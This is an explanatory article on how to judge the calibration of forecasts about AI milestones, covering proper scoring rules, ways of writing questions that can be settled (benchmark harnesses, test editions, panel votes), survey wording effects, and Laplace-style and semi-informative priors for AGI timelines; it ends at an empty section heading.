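# Calibration of forecasts about AI milestones, and when a confident probability is justified

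## What calibration means and why AI milestones rarely test it

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are often probabilities, such as a 60% chance that some system passes a given test by the end of next year, or a 10% chance that machines can do every job before 2040. Each concerns a milestone, meaning a stated AI capability or effect that has not yet arrived. Direct evidence about many milestones is thin, so anyone who relies on such a forecast needs a way to tell whether to trust it. The usual standard is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance actually happen. Meteorologists and psychologists developed most of the methods for checking calibration, but they used questions they could ask repeatedly, which is not possible for the largest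 AI milestones.

If a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% probability and eight happen, she is well calibrated on this set. If she had given each one 95%, she would have been overconfident, because her probabilities would have been closer to certainty than her accuracy warranted. Probabilities too close to 0 are also overconfident, as are intervals that are too narrow. In either case she shows no discrimination, which is the skill of giving different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't.

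Overconfidence is common. When people say they are 90% sure of an answer, they are typically right only 75% of the time, at least on moderately difficult questions, according to *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a study of how people rate their own answers to questions such as whether the Suez or the Panama Canal is longer.

### The Brier score and the log score

The best-known measure comes from Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau, who worried that forecasters would tailor their forecasts to whatever scoring system their employer used. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that leaves them nothing to gain by it. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions it is

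Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and the score runs from 0 to 1. (Brier's own version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" together, so it ran from 0 to 2.) For the forecaster who said 80%, the eight events that happened contribute 0.2² = 0.04 each and the other two contribute 0.8² = 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16. For the forecaster who said 95% the average is 0.1825.

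The log score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952, uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = (1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

In this form a perfect score is 0 and every other score is negative, so higher is better. Conventions differ, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the recent literature turns scores round so that lower is better. Applied to the ten events, the two formulas give these results:

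| Probability stated for all ten events | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | −0.693 |
| 65% | 0.1825 | −0.555 |
| 80% | 0.1600 | −0.500 |
| 95% | 0.1825 | −0.640 |
| 99% | 0.1961 | −0.929 |
| 100% | 0.2000 | minus infinity |

Both scores are best at 80%, the true frequency. The Brier score is the same for 65% and 95%, which are equally far from 80%, but the log score is clearly worse for 95%. If a forecaster says 100% and is wrong even once, her log score becomes infinitely bad, and no later forecasts can improve it.

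Under either rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has probability q but states p. Her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q) and is lowest when p = q. Brier wrote that, under his score, a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". The expected log score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), also peaks at p = q. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper, and they warn that some natural-looking rules lack it. One such rule pays the forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she believes 70%, her expected payment is proportional to 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest when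 she claims 100%, so the rule would encourage overconfidence.

### Splitting the Brier score

A single number mixes two skills with the difficulty of the questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let Pₖ be the probability in group k, nₖ the number of forecasts in it, fₖ the share of its events that happened, and f the share that happened overall. Then

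Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

- miscalibration = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − Pₖ)²
- discrimination = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)²
- uncertainty = f(1 − f)

These names follow *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023). Meteorologists more often use the names reliability, resolution and uncertainty, which can mislead because a high "reliability" term means poor calibration. The statistician Stefan Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that miscalibration is the amount by which the score would improve if each stated probability were replaced with how often the event happened when that probability was given. Discrimination is how much better those corrected forecasts score than a forecast that always states the overall frequency.

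In the example, the uncertainty term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. It depends only on the events, so no choice of probabilities can reduce it. The forecaster who said 80% has no miscalibration and no discrimination, and scores 0.16. The score of the one who said 95% also includes 0.15² = 0.0225 for miscalibration. A third forecaster gave 100% to six events, all of which happened, and 50% to the other four, two of which happened. She is also calibrated, but she distinguished the safe events from the doubtful ones, so her discrimination term is 0.06 and her score is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

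Calibration alone is therefore a modest achievement, since anyone who knows the overall frequency can be calibrated by giving it as every forecast. Discrimination alone is not enough either. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that the stated probabilities were related to how often it rained, but the forecaster still needed to adjust his scale. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives an artificial example in which a little overconfidence cancels a good deal of skill. The events have six equally common probabilities, from 5% to 55%. The forecaster states the first five exactly but says 100% whenever the truth is 55%. Her miscalibration (0.034) exceeds her discrimination (0.029), so she does worse than someone who knows nothing about the individual cases and says 30% every time.

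### Checking an interval

Many AI forecasts give a range for a date or a quantity. An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster expects to contain the true value four times in five. We can check this by taking many such intervals from the same forecaster and counting how many contain the true value once it is known. If 55 of 100 do, the intervals were too narrow, and if 98 do, they were too wide.

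Calibrated intervals must contain the truth as often as claimed, but a forecaster could meet that requirement without knowing anything. For example, giving four absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one could achieve 80%. Gneiting and Raftery ran a simulation in which three methods each produced 100,000 intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time. All three came within a tenth of a percentage point of that target, although their average widths ranged from 3.79 to 5.45. The method with the narrowest average width was not the best, because it shrank its intervals to a single point just when the uncertainty was greatest.

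Their remedy is a score that penalizes both width and misses, so lower is better. For an 80% interval, the score after rescaling is the width plus ten times the distance by which the true value fell outside the interval. Suppose a milestone arrives in 2042. A forecaster who gave 2029 to 2039 scores 40, with 10 for width and 30 for the three-year miss. A forecaster who gave 2029 to 2049 scores 20, all for width.

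### What AI forecasters measure, and who they are

Much AI forecasting concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. One of the best known, MMLU, tests knowledge across 57 subjects. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length means the time a skilled human would need. Many of the largest questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Some forecasts come from surveys and standing panels of experts, in which AI researchers and other specialists answer the same questions. Others come from superforecasters, who are people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions,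 or from platforms that collect probabilities from anyone who wishes to take part. One such platform, Metaculus, combines the forecasts of thousands of users into a median called the Community Prediction.

### Why AI milestones test calibration poorly

People can be well calibrated under good conditions. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years, and found overconfidence of only about 3%. Training and teamwork together reduced it to 1%. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports little or no overconfidence among expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters, all of whom regularly learn how their judgments turned out. The political experts whom Philip Tetlock followed in an earlier long-term study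 stayed overconfident. Moore and colleagues think the most important thing those experts lacked was timely and unambiguous feedback, and people who forecast the arrival of AGI get no feedback at all.

Nobody has a record of predicting AGI, because it is a one-time event that has not occurred. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. Even AGI's arrival would settle little about calibration. If a forecaster gives 90% to AGI by a certain year and the year passes without it, she may have been overconfident, or this may have been the one time in ten that a calibrated 90% forecast fails. The outcome would still help compare two forecasters, since it favours the one who gave it the higher probability, in proportion to the ratio of their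 probabilities, but it is only one observation.

The natural response is to pool many smaller questions, but measuring calibration well takes a lot of them. Ten are too few, because a forecaster whose 95% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will still see eight or fewer of ten events happen about 9% of the time. In an analysis of its own record, Metaculus had 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, on which the Community Prediction scored 0.207. The platform's staff simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd on the same questions and found that it would do worse than that nearly a quarter of the time. They concluded that they could not call the crowd miscalibrated, but they did not claim that it was perfectly calibrated. Several hundred questions would help, but the estimate would still be imprecise. When Siegert drew 250 forecasts at a time from his artificial forecaster, the estimates of her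 miscalibration had a standard deviation of about 0.012, against a true value of 0.034.

This arithmetic treats the questions as independent, but AI questions often are not, because many depend on the same breakthrough. Suppose ten milestones all need the same technical advance, which has an 80% chance of arriving in time, and all ten follow if it does. Then 80% is the right probability for each milestone. Either all ten happen, for a Brier score of 0.04, or none does, for a score of 0.64. The record can never show eight out of ten, so a sensible forecaster will look either too timid or wildly overconfident. Lichtenstein (1982) reviewed the relevant mathematics in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*. A forecaster with coherent beliefs who learns each outcome before making the next forecast always expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, she can expect to be calibrated on a set of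 events she regards as interchangeable only if she also regards them as independent. Someone who makes a batch of long-range AI forecasts in one afternoon gets no feedback between forecasts and can't treat the events as independent.

Definitions of AI milestones also vary. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two milestones sound much alike to an outsider, but their median dates are 69 years apart. Rewording the same definition can shift the answers by another ten to fifteen years. Unless someone fixes the meaning in advance, a forecaster who predicted "human-level AI by 2050" can argue afterwards about whether it arrived. Benchmarks are more exact, but a model may score highly because its training data included the test questions.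 A forecast of that score would then come true even though the model may lack the capability the score was supposed to show.

Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a model will pass a given MMLU score within a year and poorly calibrated on when machines will match human intelligence. Feedback on a twenty-year forecast takes twenty years to arrive. A good record on short-term questions is some evidence that a forecaster handles probabilities carefully, but how far it carries over to long-term ones is an open question.

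With so little correction from outcomes, overconfidence can persist in either direction. One forecaster might give 95% to a milestone by 2030, while another gives 5% to the same milestone before 2050. The second forecast is as strong a claim as the first, even though predicting that nothing dramatic will happen can look cautious. If both turn out wrong, they receive the same Brier score of 0.9025 and the same log score of about −3.0. The first will be shown wrong if the milestone hasn't happened by 2030. A forecaster who is confident that a milestone is decades away may go most of a career without the forecast being confirmed, although an early arrival would refute it at once. The survey behind the 2047 median had given 2060 only a year earlier, which weakens the case for citing such a median in support of a confident date, near or far.

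## Writing the milestone as a question that can be settled

"AI will do research" is a typical forecast about AI, but it is too vague for any outcome to prove it wrong. Someone who believes it can point to a chatbot that summarises papers, while someone who doubts it can insist on a machine that wins a Nobel Prize. Such a forecast can't be scored without a settlement rule, which states in writing what evidence decides the question, from which source and by what date. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) includes a checklist for writing forecasting questions from news articles, which covers the exact conditions for each outcome, the date, the source, and how precise the answer must be. Questions about AI need a few more entries, because the tests often change while the forecasts are open.

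### The capability and the threshold

Research includes finding earlier work, choosing a question, running experiments and writing up the results, and AI systems may be able to do some of these years before others. A forecaster who means whole projects in machine-learning research could write the milestone as "an AI system, given a one-page research question, runs the experiments and writes the paper without human help."

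The question writer must also decide whether a system has to perform the task or only be able to. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers when each of 39 tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if a leading, well-funded lab that decided to try would need less than a year to build a system for it. With this wording, respondents don't have to guess what the labs will want to build. But if no lab tries, somebody has to judge what would have happened, so a question meant for scoring should require a demonstration.

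The required success rate matters as much as the task. A system that writes one good paper in a hundred attempts is very different from one that succeeds half the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an analysis of METR's data by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which the time horizon at 80% success is roughly a quarter as long as at 50%. That difference is two doublings. The horizon has doubled every seven months on average since 2019, so at that pace, requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves the forecast date back by more than a year.

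Even rounding can change how a question resolves. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the company's current flagship model, gives a Tier 4 score of 98%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reports 97.6% in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* A question with a 98% threshold would resolve differently depending on which figure was used.

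### The test version and the software set-up

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the system has to work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects the model to the benchmark. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also carries the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the other.

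The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Forecasters had some warning, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar change for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, five weeks earlier.

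Suppose a question had read: "Will GPT-6 Astra score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch?" ARC Prize's results support either answer, because Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A forecaster who had said 30% would get a Brier score of 0.49 if the answer is yes and 0.09 if it is no. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported both figures on the day. Many other reports compared Astra's 99.9% with a 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol that came from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did too. The Standard harness suits a comparison between companies' models, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what a developer can get from OpenAI's model in practice, so the question writer has to choose one in advance.

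Benchmarks also change when their makers find mistakes. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, published a corrected edition in June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has 43 problems, down from 50. If the 43 problems were simply the original 50 without seven faulty ones, a model that solved 36 of the 43 and none of the faulty ones would score 72% on the old edition and 84% on the new one. Whether a forecast of "at least 80% on Tier 4" came true would then depend on the edition used.

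Uncorrected errors in a test's answer key are another problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a finding that 6.5% of MMLU questions have such errors. A model that answered every question correctly might therefore score only about 93.5%, and one that scored 97% would probably have given some wrong answers that the key marks as correct. The settlement rule should specify the edition of the test and whether later corrections count. Statistical methods can link scores on old and new editions, but they give an estimate, which is a poor basis for a yes-or-no answer.

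### The reporter, the date and the fallback

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest on AI progress in 2025 (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). One question, reproduced in *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, concerned OpenAI's "preparedness" scorecard, the company's own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four categories, including persuasion. Respondents forecast whether the ratings, before any safety measures, would exceed those of the model o1-preview by the end of 2025. In April 2025, more than eight months before the forecast period ended, OpenAI revised its framework and stopped tracking persuasion. Even if a later model was far more persuasive than o1-preview, OpenAI would no longer issue the rating needed to settle that part of the question.

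The weakness was that the developer was also the only permitted source. A better rule would name an independent evaluator, or at least a second source to use if the first stops publishing. It would also specify what to do when two permitted sources disagree.

A question with a deadline should also specify whether an announcement is enough or the model must be released. OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024, with a reported 24% on FrontierMath, but did not release it until April 2025, so a question with a deadline of 31 December 2024 could resolve either way. The date of the forecast matters too. Because o3 was announced while the AI Digest survey was open, some respondents knew its score and others did not, and a fair comparison of their accuracy has to account for that.

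Sometimes a whole benchmark falls out of use. AI companies competed for a long time on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, reported the company's audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds independent evidence, reporting that models can often name the faulty file from the problem description alone, and do so far more often for SWE-bench's own software projects than for others.

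A question about a benchmark score needs a rule for what happens if the benchmark is retired before the deadline. One option is to count a missing result as "no", which means the forecaster has to allow for the chance of retirement. If she thinks a model has an 80% chance of passing while the test is in use, and the test has a 75% chance of staying in use until the deadline, she should say about 60%. Another option is to cancel the question, in which case she can say 80%. Cancelling can distort a forecaster's record, however. Organisers tend to drop benchmarks when scores approach the maximum or when models have memorised the answers, so cancelled questions will often be ones on which scores were rising fast. Anyone who publishes a track record should list the cancelled questions too.

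With all these choices made, "AI will do research" might become:

> By 31 December 2028, will an organisation that neither built nor funded an AI system publish a trial in which the system wrote at least 10 acceptable papers out of 20? Each paper must answer a different one-page question in machine learning that had no published answer when the trial began. The system has one attempt per question, 14 days and $5,000 of computing. It may use any software that its developer offers to the public, but no human may help. A paper is acceptable if at least two of three reviewers recommend it for a leading conference. The reviewers also judge 20 papers by people and are not told which papers the system wrote. If several trials appear, the first one decides. If none appears, the question is cancelled.

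This version is far longer than the original claim, and somebody would have to pay for the trial. Using an existing benchmark is cheaper. The AI Digest survey also asked forecasters to predict the best score by the end of 2025 on "the original 7" tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems from METR. That question specifies which tasks count and costs the forecasters nothing, but a high score on seven optimisation problems is much less than most people mean by doing research. Question writers often face this trade-off between a question that is easy to settle and one that people care about.

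### Settlement by a later panel vote

When no accepted test exists, the question writer can let a group of people decide the outcome, and forecasters then predict what the group will say. The Forecasting Research Institute does this for some questions in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

One of LEAP's first questions, in 2025, led to a dispute. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The panelists then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as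 the average expert seeing a 23% chance of a rapid scenario.

In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that a share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who predicts that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario should answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that prediction. Bouchard compared this with an election forecast, where a candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote may have a 70% or 90% chance of winning, not a 55% chance.

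The pseudonymous writer titotal worked through the numbers a few weeks later in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. Imagine a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks that if it happens, the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it, and that if it doesn't, the panel still has a 20% chance of calling it rapid. The probability that the panel's most common choice is "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. To predict the share of votes, she has to combine the large share she expects if progress is rapid with the small share she expects if it is not. Her best answer then depends on how the institute scores it:

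| What the same panelist is estimating | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 23% |
| Probability that "rapid" is the panel's most common choice | 36% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid", under squared error | 35% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid", under absolute error | 20% |

LEAP used squared error, for which the best answer is the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median, which here is the small share she expects if progress is not rapid. Her belief and her forecast of the panel's choice agree if she trusts the panel completely, or if the panel's possible mistakes cancel out. titotal's claim that they agree only in the first case is therefore slightly too strong. In this example, the mistakes would cancel out if the chance of wrongly calling progress rapid were 3% instead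 of 20%. Nobody asked the panelists how they expected the panel to err, so their answers can't be converted back into beliefs.

Bouchard also objected that the report had left out the words "best matching", since a scenario can be the best match of three without being likely to come true. Bouchard considered even the slow scenario ambitious, because in it AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. With nothing slower to choose, panelists might have treated that much progress as the minimum.

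One of the report's authors replied on the forum where Bouchard had posted the criticism. He agreed to restore the missing words, but defended settling questions by panel because it lets the institute reward accuracy. He also said that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true, so no starting point would have satisfied everyone. Ezra Karger of the institute told titotal that a panel deserves more trust than any one member, since a stubborn expert might call progress rapid whatever happens. He added that asking such an expert to predict his colleagues' votes separates his own view from theirs. Karger also argued that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which had other support.

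By 2 December the institute had reworded the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This corrects the description, but it can't establish what the respondents meant. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster who answered it later said he had misread it. The critics were right about the reporting, but the institute had a good reason for its method, since nobody can score a bare opinion about whether progress was "rapid". titotal suggests asking panelists for both their own probability and a separate forecast of how the panel will vote.

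### LEAP's 2026 question on AGI

The institute used a panel vote again in spring 2026, this time for AGI. Because the panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree, the result is a real probability, though it is still a probability about a vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

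- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

A system that a company keeps to itself would not count, however capable. The panel may also vote well after the capability exists. If experts can disagree about whether the slow scenario of 2025 had already happened, a majority may take years to agree that AGI has been achieved. A vote in the 2090s would require the panel to still exist, with almost entirely new members.

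The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It is easy to quote 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but this leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100 at all. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition:

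| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% probability, and their conditional median was 2047, which implies an unconditional probability of about 40% by that year.

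These results are approximate because the median of a product is generally not the product of the medians. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 95%, 80% and 30% that agreement comes before 2100. Assuming it does, they give probabilities of 90%, 30% and 50% that it comes by 2050. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives probabilities for 2050 of about 86%, 24% and 15%, with a median of 24%. If the three conditional answers were 50%, 90% and 30% instead, neither of the original medians would change, but the median of the experts' probabilities for 2050 would be about 48%. To get the exact figure, the institute would have to multiply each expert's two answers before taking the median.

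### How wording changes the answers

Even with a clear settlement rule, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues randomly split respondents into two groups and gave both the same definition of the milestone. They gave one half fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked how likely the milestone was by each. They gave the other half fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked for the years. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the 50% point was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. Fixed years also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

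The gap between "all tasks" and "all occupations" is larger still. Survey respondents gave these years for a 50% chance:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a press report on survey results that AI Impacts published in September 2026. About 10% of the invited researchers answered, which gave 1,580 usable responses. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

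The order of the two dates makes little sense if respondents took the definitions literally. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job made up of those tasks, so full automation of occupations should come no later. Both versions of the question included an instruction to think of "feasibility, not adoption", so slow adoption shouldn't explain the delay, although Sarma and colleagues describe the question about occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. They note that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that might be among the last to go, which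 may have reminded them of obstacles.

Very small probabilities are even more sensitive to the form of the answer. Bouchard cites a 2023 publication by the Forecasting Research Institute in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered as "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The LEAP author who replied called this more a problem of measuring low probabilities than of wording. In either case, neither number can safely be quoted without saying how people were asked to answer.

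The result also depends on how the answers are analysed. Each respondent in the AI Impacts surveys gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves. If three people give a milestone 10%, 20% and 90% by 2050, the average is 40% but the median is 20%, so the year in which "researchers" reach 50% depends partly on that choice. Anyone who relies on such a date should compare it with the result under another wording or method. If the two are decades apart, the date can't support a confident forecast for a particular decade.

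## Choosing a starting probability when direct evidence is thin

For a recurring event such as rain, a forecaster can start from the base rate, which is how often the event has happened in the past. AGI has never happened, so its base rate is zero, but a forecast of 0% would be far too confident. Even when the question is well written, she needs a rule for deriving a starting probability above zero from a record with no successes.

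### Laplace's rule for a run of failures

The oldest such rule comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. With AGI the record is one of failures, but the reasoning is the same. Treat each year as a trial that succeeds with the same unknown probability p, and suppose that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the probability of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. The average over all values of p is

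∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

By the same calculation, the probability of N + n failures in a row is 1/(N + n + 1). Dividing this by 1/(N + 1) gives the probability that the next n trials fail, given that the first N did. It is (N + 1)/(N + n + 1), so

P(success within n more trials) = n/(N + n + 1)

AI research is usually dated from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. A forecaster who starts there counts 70 years without AGI by 2026, and gets a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, of success within the next ten. Another forecaster might start in 2012, when an image-recognition network called AlexNet set off the current wave of work on neural networks. She counts only 14 years without AGI, and gets 10/25, or 40%. Both dates are defensible. The first forecaster thinks decades of failure with older methods show how hard the problem is, while the second thinks they reveal little about what the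 newer methods can do.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Switching from years to months barely changes the first answer, which becomes 120/961, or 12.5%. But suppose a trial is one year of work by one researcher, and the total amount of work ever done on AI doubles over the next decade. The decade then contains as many trials as all the years before it, and the rule gives about 50%. All these estimates use the same formula and differ only in what the forecasters chose to count.

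### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021) tried to repair the rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if she had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much research and computing had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet.

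Laplace's rule gives her a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. Davidson thought this much too high, because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the very first year. A forecaster who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance within ten years, and 99% if she had counted in months. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. His version therefore has four inputs that the forecaster must choose openly:

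- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule sets it at 1. From a first-trial probability of 1/100, a hundred failures lower the chance for the next trial to 1/200. With 0.1 virtual successes it would drop to 1/1,100, and with 10 it would drop only to 1/110.
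- The start date is the point from which failures count.
- The trial can be a year, or an amount of research or computing.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/X, the formula becomes n/(X + N + n − 1), which is Laplace's rule when X is 2. For the ten years from 2026 it gives these probabilities:

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
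| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The start date hardly matters for someone who never expected quick success, because she learns little from 70 years of failure. For the same reason, the failures so far can't justify a very low forecast. Davidson found that a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 would mostly reflect a belief, held before any research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

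He preferred a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100 for calendar years, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He then tried two other kinds of trial, one of which was a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He set its probability so that the forecast would match the calendar-year forecast if AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. Judging by published papers, AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so each year counted as roughly two and a half years of growth at the average rate. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 years, and the next 16 count as about 40. The formula gives 40/498, or 8%, twice the figure for calendar years.

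The other trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing anyone had used to train a single AI system. Computing was growing faster still, so the probabilities rose again:

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined three kinds of trial, reserved some weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. For 2100 he gave 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. He said he had set the weights by intuition.

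One of Davidson's assumptions, about training costs, already looks dated. His central probability based on computing is the average of 11%, from a cautious case in which the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million, and 20%, from a case in which it costs $100 billion. In a comment under *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 post on a later model of Davidson's, John Crox cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train. That is already above the cautious case, more than ten years early, so the same method would now give a probability closer to 20%.

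A more basic objection came from a commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong. The commenter called the framework useless, arguing that a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson replies that nobody has to believe in literal trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means a 50% chance of success within 299 years of effort, and a forecaster can think about that claim directly. This addresses the objection about meaning, but the forecaster still needs a reason to choose 299 years over 99 or 999.

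### Which past cases count

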